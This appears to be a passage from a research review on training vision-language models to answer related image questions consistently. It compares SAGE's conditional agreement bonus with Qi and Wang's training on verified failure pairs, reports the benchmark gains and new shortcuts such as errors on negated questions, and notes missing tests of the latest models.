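SAGE gives its agreement bonus only if at least one of the two answers is correct. In a valid pair, answers that agree are either both right or both wrong, so in practice the bonus goes only to pairs with two correct answers. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with and without this condition. The first column is its average over 13 benchmarks, and the others are shares of all test pairs.

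| | Benchmark average | Both right | Consistent but wrong | Total consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.8 | 24.1% | 37.3% | 61.4% |
| Accuracy reward, original questions only | 47.7 | 28.8% | 33.5% | 62.3% |
| Accuracy reward, original and changed questions | 51.4 | 35.3% | 33.6% | 68.9% |
| Agreement bonus without the condition | 49.4 | 38.4% | 42.7% | 81.1% |
| Full SAGE | 52.9 | 45.7% | 30.2% | 75.9% |

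Anyone choosing a training method from the last column alone would have picked the wrong one. The unconditional bonus produced the most consistent model, but more than half of its consistent pairs were wrong. It also scored lower on the benchmarks than the model trained on the same kinds of pairs with no agreement bonus.

Even the conditional bonus contributed little. With its weight set to zero, the average score was 51.6 and consistency was 74.9%, so nearly all of SAGE's gain came from the changed questions, their correct answers and the choice of changes to practise. Liu and colleagues prove that the bonus can cancel out. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the bonus adds the same amount to every correct answer in a group and nothing to the wrong ones. The training method then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's spread, which removes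 the bonus's effect.

SAGE also helped with changes that were not in the model's training, raising the share of pairs with both answers right from 22.3% to 43.1%. This suggests that the model learned more than how to handle the changes it was trained on, although most of the results come from single training runs. Targeted training mattered more than size in this study. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model trained with SAGE beat the 8-billion-parameter model without SAGE training on all seven spatial benchmarks.

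### Training a model on its own failures

Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, tried a simpler approach. They generated 2.5 million pairs of yes/no questions with opposite answers, such as "Is the car above the skateboard?" and "Is the car below the skateboard?", then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on pairs it had failed.

One of the authors checked 100 of these failures and found that 45 were clear model errors, 37 had a wrong answer key and 18 were ambiguous. Searching for failures tends to pick out questions with wrong keys, because a correct answer to one of them counts as a failure. Qi and Wang therefore had three other models answer each question without seeing the key, and kept a pair only if the majority agreed with the key on both questions. They kept about a third of the failures they checked.

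After training on 12,000 of the remaining pairs, mixed with general examples, the model got both answers right on 82.8% of similar failures it had not seen, up from 10.0%. But a simple classifier that read only the questions got 73.2% of these pairs right, so the score is weak evidence about the model's vision. A fairer test used pairs drawn regardless of whether the model had failed them, with new answers from one of the authors.

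| Pairs with both answers right | Before training | After training | Trained on unchecked failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 66.7% | 96.8% | 96.2% |
| Negation | 88.7% | 79.7% | 37.8% |
| All types | 87.4% | 92.4% | 80.8% |

Most of the spatial gain came from "above" and "below", on which the untrained model got only 42.9% of pairs right, compared with 91.8% for "left" and "right". The gain also held when the team swapped the two objects in the questions, a change similar to the cup and plate example. The trained model's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance.

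The loss on negation came entirely from questions about absent objects, which were rare in the training pairs. The model had learned which answer usually fits the wording of a negated question, and that answer is wrong when the object is absent. This shortcut became much stronger without the check by other models, and none of the five benchmarks the team used during development revealed it.

Training also created new contradictions that multiple-choice accuracy did not reveal. Qi and Wang tested the model on a separate set of photographs, 103 of which show one object under another. The model chose the correct caption from four options for every one of these 103 photographs, both before and after training. When asked yes/no questions about the same photographs, the trained model almost always agreed that the object was "under" the other, but it also agreed that it was "on" the other 70.3%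 of the time, up from 11.7% before training.

The model could still recognise the relation. When the questions used "below" and "above" instead, it answered both correctly for 99.6% of these photographs. This favours the expression view, but the cause remains unclear. Training without any questions about spatial direction produced the same false "on" answers.

The shorter answers also made the model worse at matching captions to images. Before training, it usually described two images before choosing which one matched a caption, and it chose correctly for both of two opposite captions in 74.3% of cases. After training, it answered with a single word and got both captions right in 49.6% of cases, often picking the same image for both. Training on the general examples alone had the same effect. Telling the trained model to describe the images first recovered 10.7 points on average, so written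 reasoning helps when it makes a model record what each image shows before it answers.

### The latest models

Published tests of whether GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2 gives consistent answers to related questions about an image are hard to find. Studies of slightly smaller or older models measure other things. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asks GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to predict their own accuracy on kinds of visual question, such as counting. *Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026) recolours medical images and asks GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models the same question each time. It also repeats the question with an unchanged grey image, to separate the effect of colour from random variation. This is a careful test of whether one answer is stable, but it can't show whether answers to different questions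 are consistent with each other.

Some of the missing results may need little new work. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* lists six spatial benchmarks with related tasks about the same items but no analysis of whether the answers agree. If the benchmarks' developers kept each model's individual answers, they could count the contradictions without rerunning the models and compare the count with the number expected from each model's accuracy on the same questions.
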